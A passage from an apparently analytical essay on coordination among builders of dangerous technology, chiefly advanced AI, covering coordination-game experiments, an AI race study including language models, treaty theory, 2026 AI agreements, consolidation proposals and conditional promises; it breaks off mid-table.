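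Participants in these experiments lost nothing when a mouse died or a donation disappeared. A shared catastrophe would hurt the builders too, which can put them in an assurance game. *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) tested whether people in such a game reach the better outcome when they cannot communicate.

In the main experiment, 107 American students played in seven groups of 14 to 16. In each of ten rounds, everyone picked a whole number from 1 to 7, and then learned the lowest number in the group. A player's pay in dollars was

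0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest number in the group) − 0.10 × (own number)

Each player earned $1.30 if everyone picked 7 and $0.70 if everyone picked 1. A player who picked 7 when someone else picked 1 earned only $0.10. Picking a high number is like careful restraint, where a builder gives something up and benefits only if everyone else is careful too. Everyone picking 7 and everyone picking 1 are both equilibria.

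Many students began by picking high numbers, but the lowest number picked soon fell to 1 in all seven groups. By the tenth round, 72% were picking 1. When students later played repeatedly with the same partner, most pairs reached 7.

To see why group size matters so much, suppose players choose only between 1 and 7. Picking 1 guarantees $0.70, while picking 7 earns $1.30 if everyone else does too and $0.10 if anyone picks 1. Picking 7 therefore earns more on average only if the chance that everyone else picks it is above 50%. In a pair, the other player must be more than 50% likely to pick 7. In a group of 15 whose members choose independently, each of the other 14 must be about 95% likely to pick it.

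The result also weakens Polborn's argument that more than two builders can be safer than two, because that argument relies on builders settling at the best equilibrium. The best equilibrium in the experiment paid each student almost twice as much as the worst, yet the large groups still ended up at the worst. An additional builder could therefore lower the risk at the best equilibrium while making the group less likely to reach it.

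Pairs settled on the best outcome less reliably when partners changed every round, so part of the success of fixed pairs came from learning to trust a particular person. In *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, Weber (2006) found that large groups could coordinate better if they started small than if they started large. The experiment began with pairs and slowly added people who had seen how the group had behaved so far. An industry also grows one company at a time, although a company that joins to overtake the leaders has less reason to adopt their habits.

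### A known danger line and an unknown one

The students knew what each combination of numbers would earn, but builders of a dangerous technology rarely know how far they can go before a disaster occurs. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, studied this difference with groups of ten students in Germany. Members could contribute some of their own money to a common total, and everyone suffered a large loss if the total fell below a threshold. Before contributing, they could propose a target and pledge an amount, but the pledges were not binding.

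Most groups reached the threshold when they knew it was 150 units, but they almost always fell short when they knew only that it was between 100 and 200. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference if groups knew the threshold.

Suppose that each unit costs its contributor €1 and that missing the threshold costs each of the ten members €15. If the threshold is known to be 150 and the group has contributed 149 units, a member who adds one more spends €1 to avoid losing €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 with equal probability, one more unit lowers the chance of missing it by only one percentage point. That is worth €1.50 to the group but only €0.15 to the contributor, which is less than the unit costs. Uncertainty about the threshold can therefore turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

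Groups facing an unknown threshold tended to propose ambitious targets but then contributed too little to meet them. Agreeing on a goal did not remove each member's reason to give less. In *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) varied how uncertain the threshold was. Groups often succeeded when the possible range was narrow and almost always failed when it was wide. Learning a little more about the threshold may therefore change nothing unless it makes the range narrow enough.

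Advanced AI resembles the uncertain case, because nobody knows at what level of capability a system would escape control. Each step forward adds a small, disputed amount of danger, while most of the reward goes to the company that takes the step. But these experiments all used groups of ten, so they do not show whether smaller groups would have coped better with the uncertainty.

### Two games about an AI race

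In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested what people do when caution also makes them fall behind in a race. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Participants played in pairs, each as a company that chose Safe or Unsafe development in each round. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe moved it one and a half. Unsafe also earned more in the round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

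The company in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and companies that tied split the prize. But winners, unlike losers, could suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned. A winner's chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which it had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

After the first round, people chose Unsafe about 56% of the time, whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered a prediction that people would choose it less often at 90%. People's general willingness to take risks, measured with a separate gamble, also did not predict their choices.

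The design helps explain why the higher maximum had so little effect. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the rival always chooses Safe. A company that also always chooses Safe ties and earns 59 units. Choosing Unsafe in a single round is enough to win and raises the company's expected earnings to 99 units under the 90% maximum or 103 under the 60% maximum, so the temptation is almost the same in both versions.

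The researchers later added the version with a 10% maximum, in which people chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference is hard to interpret because 69% of its participants were from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% version. After adjusting for nationality and other characteristics, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between the versions.

The finding in the title is weaker than the title suggests, and it came from an exploratory analysis after the original predictions had failed. Players who were further behind chose Unsafe more often only when both players had just chosen Safe, and this result was statistically significant only after adjusting for first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated association was slightly negative.

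The evidence that people respond to a rival's last move is somewhat better. For a player who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. But the size of this effect depends on the method. In the analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the effect was just short of statistical significance.

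All the races had two players, so they provide no evidence about larger groups. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had language models play the same game, then extended it to three, four and five companies. In the two-player game, the seven models they compared with people chose Unsafe between 17% (GPT-5-nano) and 83% (Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite) of the time in the first five rounds, compared with 56% for people. Two small OpenAI models played the larger races.

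| Companies in the race | Unsafe choices, GPT-5-nano | Unsafe choices, GPT-5.4-nano | Units each company earns in a round if all choose Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.2% | 83.7% | 0.33 |
| 4 | 26.8% | 87.0% | 0 |
| 5 | 21.9% | 84.0% | −0.20 |

Neither model became steadily less safe as the number of companies grew. Pham and colleagues do not attribute the differences to group size, because the rules changed along with the number of companies. As the last column shows, companies that all choose Safe share a fixed benefit, so each earns less when there are more of them. In the two-company game, each would earn 1 unit. The larger races also had longer prompts, and each combination of model, risk level and group size had only ten races.

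The models' choices may not reflect much strategy. Pham and colleagues tested another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on its understanding of the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected earnings only 17% of the time. Wording also affected choices far more than the number of companies did. Changing the description of a company's head from very cautious to very risk-loving raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. These results are weak evidence of how companies run by people would respond to another rival.

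### From students to companies and states

None of these experiments reproduces a builder's whole situation. In the mouse, donation and vaccine experiments, the harm fell on others. In the number game and the threshold game, everyone shared the loss, but nobody could win a prize by getting ahead. In the race between people, there was a prize, but only the winner could suffer a setback. We therefore cannot use the percentages to estimate how likely an AI company or a state is to abstain.

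Not being decisive probably affects developers in the same direction as it affected people in the experiments, since the effect appeared with mice, donations and vaccines. People also use the excuse that someone else would do it anyway when much more is at stake. Falk and colleagues quote Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who helped hide Enron's losses, as saying that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO", although he added that this did not excuse him. They also cite Boris Johnson, who as British foreign secretary in 2016 defended arms sales to Saudi Arabia by saying that other Western countries would quickly take Britain's place. Both men were defending decisions already made, so their words don't show that the excuse led to those decisions.

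Companies routinely study their rivals, whereas the students guessed badly what others would do. If a company knows that a rival will certainly build, what the students did in the second round may predict the company's choice better than what they did in the first. Better information can also strengthen restraint. A company with two identifiable rivals may find that neither is ready to build, in which case its own choice determines whether the technology gets built. Falk and colleagues compared one person with eight, and Van Huyck and colleagues compared pairs with groups of 14 or more, so neither experiment shows the group size at which restraint starts to fail.

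Unlike companies and governments, the large groups in the number game could not talk. Talking might well have helped those students, who all wanted the same outcome and lacked only confidence in one another. It would help less in a group facing an unknown threshold, because the students in that experiment could make proposals and pledges and still fell short.

Larger stakes do not by themselves solve the threshold problem either. If every sum in the example above were a billion times larger, the ratio of the contributor's cost to the expected saving would still be 1 to 0.15. The size of the loss relative to what a builder gives up by holding back matters more. In the example, the loss was 15 times the cost of a unit. If it were 200 times the cost, lowering the chance of disaster by one percentage point would save the contributor an expected 2 for a cost of 1, so contributing would be worthwhile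 even if nobody knew where the threshold lay. A builder that expects to die in a catastrophe might consider the loss that large, but one that bears only a small share of the harm would not.

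## Which builders an agreement must cover, and whether to have fewer of them

An agreement to hold back restrains only the builders that join it. If all builders share one risk, a single outsider can still cause the catastrophe. If each builder adds a separate risk, the agreement helps even when some stay out. For example, five builders that each have a 4% chance of causing a disaster create a total risk of about 18%, which falls to 4% if four of them abstain. Advanced AI probably carries both kinds of risk, so a partial agreement would remove only some of the danger.

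### Counting the builders

Before choosing whom to invite, negotiators need a list of everyone who could build the technology before the agreement ends. They can draw one up in five steps:

1. Define the capability that nobody should reach.
2. List what it takes to get there, such as money, equipment, skilled people and knowledge.
3. Count the parties that have all of it today.
4. For each party that lacks something, estimate when it could buy, develop, copy or steal it.
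5. Compare those dates with the planned life of the agreement. Any party that could build before the end must either join or stay without something it needs.

For AI, the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough starting point for the third step. It reports that 12 companies published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models. That count is only a proxy, because a company can publish such a plan without being close to the leading developers, and a secretive builder would not publish one.

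The fourth step is harder, because the cost of training the leading models is rising while the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability is falling. Epoch AI, a group that measures AI progress, estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, which limits how many companies can afford to lead. Another Epoch AI study from 2024 found that the computation needed for a given performance in language models had halved about every eight months, and the group has also estimated that computation per dollar on AI chips rises about 30% a year. If both trends continued, the cost of reaching a given level would fall by a factor of about 3.7 a year.

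Suppose a dangerous system costs $4 billion to train today, and the cost falls by three-quarters each year. Five organisations can afford it now, 20 can afford the $1 billion it will cost in a year, and 100 can afford the $250 million it will cost in two years. A two-year agreement among the first five would leave out 95 possible builders by the end. These budgets are invented, and most organisations with the money would lack the chips or the staff. Still, an agreement meant to keep everyone below a fixed level of danger has to cover more builders every year, even if fewer are competing for first place.

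The number of builders can also rise suddenly if a builder releases the weights of a dangerous model or a thief copies them. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model without paying for training, the main cost of building it.

Negotiators can sometimes bind a supplier that every builder needs instead of identifying each builder. One Dutch company, ASML, sells the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the chips themselves. An agreement that included both companies and their governments would affect even builders that nobody had identified. It would have less effect on chips already sold and no effect on model weights already released.

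### How much time a pact among the leaders buys

If the leading builders agree to stop and the best outsider carries on, the outsider eventually reaches the dangerous level the leaders were trying to avoid. Suppose the leaders are L months ahead and would have reached that level in m months. If the outsider continues at the leaders' old pace, it gets there in L + m months, so the agreement delays the danger by L months, whatever the value of m.

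If the outsider moves at v times the leaders' old pace, it arrives after (L + m)/v months, and the delay is (L + m)/v − m. The table shows the delay when the leaders were 18 months from the dangerous level.

| Leaders' lead | Outsider slows to 75% | Outsider keeps the leaders' old pace | Outsider speeds up to 125% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 15 months | 7 months | 2 months |
| 12 months | 22 months | 12 months | 6 months |
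| 24 months | 38 months | 24 months | 16 months |

An outsider may slow down once the leaders stop, because it has been copying their methods or training on their models' output. It may speed up if the leaders' investors and researchers move to it, or if its government sees a chance to win. The leaders' head start over the outsider is a reasonable first estimate of how much time a pact among them can gain, but the outsider's reaction matters about as much.

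Estimates of the lead also differ. President Trump said in September 2026 that the United States led China by "at least a year", and perhaps by up to two, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. The best models with public weights are mostly Chinese, so a similar gap separates the leading developers from anyone with enough computers to run a downloaded model.

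The gap in chips appears to be wider. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying in November 2026 that China was probably "many years behind" in building its own chips. Bessent was defending American policy, but the gap can be long in chips and short in models, because followers can rent computers abroad, use more of the older chips and avoid experiments that the leaders have already shown to be useless. Negotiators who measured the lead in chips alone would expect a pact to last longer than it could.

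Leaders have misjudged how long a rival would need to build a dangerous technology. After the Second World War, General Groves expected the Soviet Union to need as long as twenty years to build an atomic bomb, but it took four.

The leaders could pause without using up their whole lead. With a seven-month lead, they could stop for four months and still finish three months before an outsider that kept working at the leaders' old pace. Dario Amodei's essay of September 2026 described a slowdown of this kind. How useful a pause of four or seven months would be depends on what safety researchers could do in that time. A longer pause would require either the outsider's agreement or some way of slowing the outsider down.

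### Why agreements that enforce themselves are often small

No court can force a sovereign state to stay in a treaty. In 1994 the economist Scott Barrett worked out which environmental treaties could survive without such enforcement. In his theory, a treaty is self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

Suppose ten states can each build a technology, and each project carries its own risk. A state that holds back gives up 2.5, and all ten states, including that one, gain 1 each. A state that holds back alone loses 1.5. If all ten hold back, each gains 10 − 2.5 = 7.5.

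Now suppose that the members of a treaty hold back only if doing so makes them better off as a group. Two members would each lose 0.5 (2 − 2.5), so they would keep building. Three members would each gain 0.5 (3 − 2.5), so they would hold back. If one of the three left, the other two would resume building and the leaver would get nothing, so it stays. A fourth member would gain 1.5 (4 − 2.5), but it would gain 3 by leaving, because the other three would still hold back. The treaty therefore ends up with three members, and the seven outsiders each gain 3, six times as much as each member.

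The result would be the same with a hundred states, since three would still be enough to make the treaty worthwhile for its members. If a state gave up 9.5 by holding back, instead of 2.5, all ten states would have to take part, and the full treaty would be stable, but each would gain only 0.5. Barrett found more generally that a self-enforcing treaty can have many members when cooperation gains them little, but tends to stay small when cooperation would gain them a lot.

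If the risk is shared and one outsider is enough to cause the catastrophe, a state that leaves the treaty cannot enjoy the safety that the others provide. The builders may then be in an assurance game, where a treaty is stable once everyone has joined. Getting every builder to join is difficult, and a single builder that thinks the danger is small can make everyone else's restraint pointless.

Many treaties contain a minimum-participation clause, under which nobody has any obligations until a set number of states have joined. In an assurance game, this may be enough to get every builder to hold back. In the earlier example of 100 builders that share one risk, each would hold back only if it were almost 98% sure that each of the others would too. If the treaty takes effect only when all 100 have joined, a builder can sign without that confidence, because it gives nothing up until the rest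 have signed. However, any one of the 100 can then block the treaty by refusing to join.

The clause is less effective for the ten states with separate risks. If the treaty requires all ten, a state that leaves is supposed to end it and lose its own gain of 7.5. But the other nine would still gain 6.5 each by continuing without it. A state that expects this can leave and gain 9. Barrett's treaties therefore have to rely on threats that members would still want to carry out after a state had left.

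Trade restrictions can provide such a threat. Barrett's leading example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. To take effect, it needed ratification by at least 11 states accounting for two-thirds of world consumption of those chemicals. It restricted members' trade in the chemicals with states that stayed out. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

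Suppose that members of the ten-state treaty stop trading with outsiders, and that each broken trading link lowers the payoff of both states by 0.5. The table shows a state's payoff from staying out and from joining.

| Existing members | Staying out | Joining |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 7.5 |

With three members, outsiders still prefer to stay out. Once there are more than six, each outsider does better by joining, so a clause that brought the treaty into force at seven members would lead all ten to join. The clause and the trade restriction work best together, because the clause brings in enough members for the restriction to make staying out worse than joining.

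Advanced chips, rented computing power and access to the best models could play the same role for AI. At their June 2026 summit, leaders of the G7, a group of wealthy democracies, discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models, according to News Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). If access depended on accepting limits on development, the scheme would give outsiders a reason to join.

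A trade measure draws an outsider into an agreement only if joining would end the measure. American restrictions on chip sales to China come with no such public offer. The most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers could license in November 2026 was the H200, from the company's second tier, and on 16 November the Commerce Department also tightened access to chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Trump said in September that he was "not looking to open it up". Because Washington has not publicly offered China better chips in return for restraint, the restrictions may slow China down but give it no reason to hold back.

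### Four attempts to hold back

Scientists have tried several times to stop or delay work they considered dangerous. The attempts differed in how many people had to cooperate and in how much an outsider could gain by continuing the work.

In early 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist working in New York, asked colleagues to keep quiet about whether a splitting uranium nucleus releases spare neutrons, which a chain reaction would need. Only a few laboratories could make the measurement. Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi and others in America, but Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris declined, replying by cable that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, because the American press had already reported related work in Washington. In April the Paris group published an estimate of about 3.5 neutrons per fission. Within days, the Hamburg chemist Paul Harteck and a colleague wrote to the German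 war ministry about the possibility of a new explosive. The Americans gave up on secrecy and published their results too.

There were very few builders, but anything one group published was available to all, so one refusal was enough to defeat the first attempt at secrecy. A second attempt in 1940 worked better because it bound the journals as well as the physicists. The American physicist Gregory Breit persuaded editors to send papers on fission to a committee, which could ask the writers to delay publication. Physicists at Columbia also kept secret their finding that pure graphite could serve in a reactor. German physicists, who had tested impure graphite, turned to heavy water, which was much harder to get. Secrecy also had a drawback, because in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American papers on fission had stopped and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project.

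The 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research also began in a small field. Paul Berg and ten other American scientists asked colleagues around the world to put off two kinds of experiment, one involving antibiotic resistance and toxins and the other involving viruses. Few laboratories had the skills to do this work, and most of them relied on public grants, which a scientist who ignored the pause risked losing. Scientists gave up little by waiting, because nobody yet had a product to sell and the pause lasted only about seven months, until the conference at Asilomar. The American guidelines that followed in 1976 formally bound only federally funded work, though companies largely chose to follow them.

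Soviet scientists attended Asilomar while their government was secretly expanding a biological weapons programme that was much larger than any laboratory and would use the new techniques. The biologists' agreement could not restrain that programme. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that scientists who share funders can restrain each other when little is at stake, but it is weak evidence about states with military aims.

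Gene editing had many more potential builders. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. By then the editing tool CRISPR was cheap, and any team with a capable laboratory and the help of a fertility clinic could try. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Several American scientists had known of his plans, but there was no authority they clearly had to report them to. A Chinese court later sentenced He to three years in prison, and China has since made such work a specific crime.

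The norm had bound nobody in particular, so a single person could break it. It survived because the breach harmed the children involved but did not make other scientists' restraint useless. When a Russian biologist announced similar plans in 2019, Russia's health ministry called them premature. When each builder's risk is separate, a norm that fails once may still prevent most of the later cases. If editing the twins had endangered everyone, one failure would have been enough to cause the harm the norm was meant to prevent.

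In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that ordinary life uses. Immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise mirror bacteria, which could then spread through people, animals and plants. Some of the scientists had been working towards mirror cells. The group judged that nobody was likely to succeed for at least a decade, and recommended that nobody try unless new evidence showed it to be safe.

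This attempt began earlier than the other three, before anyone could build a mirror cell. There is also little to gain from building one, since chemists can already make useful mirror-image molecules without a living organism. But the call is voluntary, and more laboratories will gain the necessary skills over the decade it is meant to cover. Funders and governments could use that time to restrict the few steps that lead only to a complete mirror cell. Negotiators of an AI agreement are starting later, when several companies are already closely matched and the potential gain is very large.

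### Whom the agreements of 2026 cover

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes much of the one-page document. The signatories agree that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Each company promises controls that monitor its models during training and use, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of its board to oversee the results. The companies also agree to meet regularly to set standards.

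The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains that the accord has no legal force, sets no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise compliance. The accord also doesn't specify who the auditors will be or what they must test. Of the six companies that signed, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI develop leading models, and Nvidia supplies the chips. Amazon's founder and the heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

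The accord does not limit the speed of development, which restricts what even perfect compliance could achieve. In Gan's model, if the audits led three racing laboratories to raise the share of computing power they use for safety from 5% to 25%, they would also raise the share they use for capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. With the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, it would be 4%. The difference arises because a laboratory that feels safer still gains as much as before by finishing first. This reason does not depend on Gan's illustrative scenario, although the figures do.

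The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries as signatories (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Bessent took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign. Leaders from Britain and Japan also took part, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), but neither country signed.

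The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating models, a public collection of results that are safe to publish, and better warnings about serious incidents. Developers promise to let qualified outsiders evaluate their systems and to include ways to shut them down. The declaration sets no shared limit on risk. The official text, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), states that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. Yet the signatories committed without waiting for a minimum number of others to join. Nobody loses anything by staying out, and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that it is unclear how anyone will enforce the promises.

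| Developer | White House Accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic | Signed | Signed |
| Google, Meta, xAI | Signed | Did not sign |
| Microsoft, Mistral, Cohere | Did not sign | Signed |
| Chinese developers | Did not sign | Did not sign |

Only two developers signed both documents, and no Chinese developer signed either. These gaps matter less than they would in a pact to stop building, because a company that accepts an audit gives up little to a rival that refuses one. Small commitments can hold without full membership, which fits Barrett's theory, but they leave most of the danger in place. Hugging Face, which hosts downloadable models, may be one of the more useful Paris signatories, since a rule about which weights it hosts could affect many smaller builders.

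Talks between the United States and China include the two states that matter most, but have so far dealt mainly with the use of AI and with accidents. At their September summit in Washington, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. Trump said at the same time that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that three days after the summit, at the signing of the White House accord, he predicted a race with one winner and probably no second place. A leader who believes that sees a very large prize in winning and a great deal to lose by waiting.

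According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This goes further than the November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons, as KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reported. The Chinese news agency Xinhua gave a broader and vaguer version, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained which operations count as major or how anyone would monitor compliance. The agreement does not limit how fast either country develops AI, and Bessent himself said that it would not affect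 the competition for AI supremacy.

Other governments have made a more ambitious proposal. In September, 20 countries, including Canada, Germany, South Africa and Turkey, called on United Nations members to explore an international institution that would set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crossed certain levels of capability. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that on the same day Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Few of the leading builders operate mainly from the countries named in the report, so these governments have little to give up or withhold. The European Union's market and Dutch chipmaking machines could give some of them more influence over the builders than their own AI industries do.

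A proposed American law, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would go further than any of these documents. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026. According to the magazine *Reason*, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development. A law binds companies that refuse to sign anything and companies that do not yet exist, so it would cover future American builders, though not builders in China. If other countries did nothing, the ban would delay superintelligence by roughly the length of the American lead, more or less depending on how builders elsewhere reacted, and some American builders might move abroad. The ban would achieve far more as half of an agreement with Beijing.

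### Reducing the number of builders

If an agreement has to cover too many builders, governments can try to reduce their number. A smaller group is easier to count, persuade and watch. It also contains fewer people who might misjudge the danger. It is less certain whether fewer rivals would each take more care, because the models of competition give conflicting results.

Mergers directly reduce the number of builders but don't affect those outside the merger. If the five leading American companies merged, they could use their lead to work on safety without fearing one another. They would still have to worry about China and about any new company that their former employees started. Competition law is also an obstacle to such mergers.

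Under a licensing system, only builders with a government's permission could train the most powerful models. The regulator would have to decide which models count, and the amount of computation used in training is the easiest thing to measure. But if the computation needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a builder needs only an eighth as much after two years. A fixed limit would then not cover some models as capable as those it was meant to cover. Lowering the limit every year would keep the dangerous models covered, but it would also bring in many more builders with harmless projects.

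Chip controls keep outsiders from becoming builders, or slow them down. Suppose the leaders stop 18 months short of the dangerous level, with a 12-month lead. An outsider held to 75% of its old pace would reach that level in 40 months, 22 months later than the leaders would have. If the outsider developed its own chips and returned to full speed after two years, it would arrive in 36 months, and the delay would shrink to 18. Bessent said in November that China was ordering few H200s while it tried to build its own supply. The controls may be pushing China to do without American chips. If so, they gain time now but weaken a future bargain that would use chips as a reward.

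### The case for one joint project, and its critics

The most complete form of consolidation is a single project that pools the leading builders' staff and computers while everyone else agrees not to build. Some proposals would include rival states, on the model of CERN, the European physics laboratory. Others would unite only the builders on one side. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence first. An international project could end a race between states, while a national one ends the race at home and may intensify the race abroad.

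A joint project would remove its members' reason to race each other and give inspectors only one place to watch. It could also improve security. If each of five companies has a 10% chance of having its model weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft is 41%. A single well-guarded project would be safer if its own chance of theft were below 41%, although it would also be a more valuable target than any of the five companies.

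A single project's judgment would depend on how it made decisions. As in the earlier example of five builders, a majority vote would prevent more mistakes than one director would, as long as the members still formed independent opinions. But members who share a building, a budget and a boss may not think independently for long, and voting would then lose most of its advantage.

Separate companies can also check each other. In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of safety tests each had run on the other's models. A single project would have no rival with the same skills and an interest in finding its mistakes. Employees who objected to its decisions would find it harder to resign, because they would have nowhere else to do similar work. Outside auditors could replace some of these checks, provided the project did not control their access.

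In 2024, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought argued that, on balance, the West should not have just one project to build artificial general intelligence. They found the effects on the race with China and on security uncertain. Their main objection was that whoever ran the project could gain unmatched economic and military power, with no other company or agency strong enough to resist. This danger is different from a shared catastrophe, and a single project that reduced the risk of losing control of AI could still increase the risk that a few people would use AI to take control of a country.

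A bid for monopoly can also alarm those it leaves out. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rival states would rather sabotage such a project than accept permanent inferiority. They thought the United States could not hide a Manhattan Project for AI, and that attempting one might provoke sabotage. Their argument depends on rivals believing that the winner could dominate them. If rivals could tolerate coming second, they would have less reason to sabotage the project, but the project would also be less valuable.

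The early history of nuclear weapons supports the concern about provocation. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would own or manage the dangerous parts of atomic energy worldwide. America would keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union refused the plan, which would have required it to accept inspection and stop its own programme first. In the same year Congress tried to keep the United States the only builder by passing a law that cut off nuclear cooperation even with Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb. The British government responded in January 1947 by deciding to build its own.

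A smaller dispute of this kind arose in June 2026, when the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models. President Macron of France welcomed the recognition that such models could be dangerous, but called the measure a "strictly nationalist" reaction, according to SecurityWeek. France already has its own builder, Mistral. Allies that cannot count on access to American models have more reason to fund alternatives, and each new builder is one more party that a future agreement has to cover. The "trusted partners" scheme that the G7 discussed the same month could weaken that incentive if allies trusted it to last.

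A common limit on speed would avoid some of these drawbacks. In Gan's model, the common rule slows three laboratories that remain separate. The companies could still test each other's models and hire each other's dissenters, and no single director would control the technology. Like a merger, the rule would have to include the strongest outsider or end by the time that outsider caught up. Unlike a merger, it could be lifted later without breaking up the most powerful organisation in the world.

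## Promises to hold back if the others do

A builder that slows down alone may lose its position and reduce the danger only a little. It can limit its loss by promising to hold back only if certain others do too. It gives up almost nothing while the others keep building, and its promise gives each of them a reason to join, because joining may lead the rest to stop.

### What the condition changes

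In the assurance game with scores from 1 to 4, a builder gets 4 if both builders hold back, 3 if it alone goes ahead, 2 if both go ahead and 1 if it alone holds back. Suppose it thinks there is only a 10% chance that its rival will hold back. Holding back without conditions earns an average of 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3. Going ahead earns 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.1, so the builder goes ahead.

Now suppose the two builders can sign a promise that binds neither until both have signed. If the rival is 10% likely to sign, a builder who signs can expect 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.2. A builder who refuses gets 2, because the promise never takes effect and both go ahead. Signing is better however small the chance that the rival signs, because it no longer carries the risk of holding back alone.

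Signing also benefits builders in a prisoner's dilemma, where they each score 3 if they hold back together. But once the promise is in force, a builder in a prisoner's dilemma gains by breaking it (4 instead of 3), while a builder in an assurance game loses (3 instead of 4). The promise can therefore work without a penalty in an assurance game, provided each side can see that the other is keeping it.

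*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) identifies five factors that help AI companies cooperate. One is trust, which in this game is how likely a builder thinks its rival is to hold back. The other four correspond to the scores. Companies are more likely to cooperate if they gain a lot by holding back together, lose little by holding back alone, gain little by going ahead alone, and all suffer if everyone goes ahead.

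Making a promise conditional removes the loss from holding back alone, but reducing that loss also helps. With the original scores, a builder holds back unconditionally only if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. If holding back alone scored 1.8 instead of 1, a likelihood of about 17% would be enough.

Askell and colleagues define cooperation as keeping up an acceptable level of investment in safety, so companies can cooperate and still compete on everything else. They note that drug companies also gain by reaching the market early, yet do not usually race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and customers penalize those companies for failures. They also warn that very rapid progress in AI would weaken cooperation, because companies have less reason to keep their promises when they do not expect to deal with each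 other for long.

### Designs for a conditional promise

Negotiators can write the condition in several ways.

| Design | Trigger | Who judges | What goes wrong with more parties |
|---|---|---|---|
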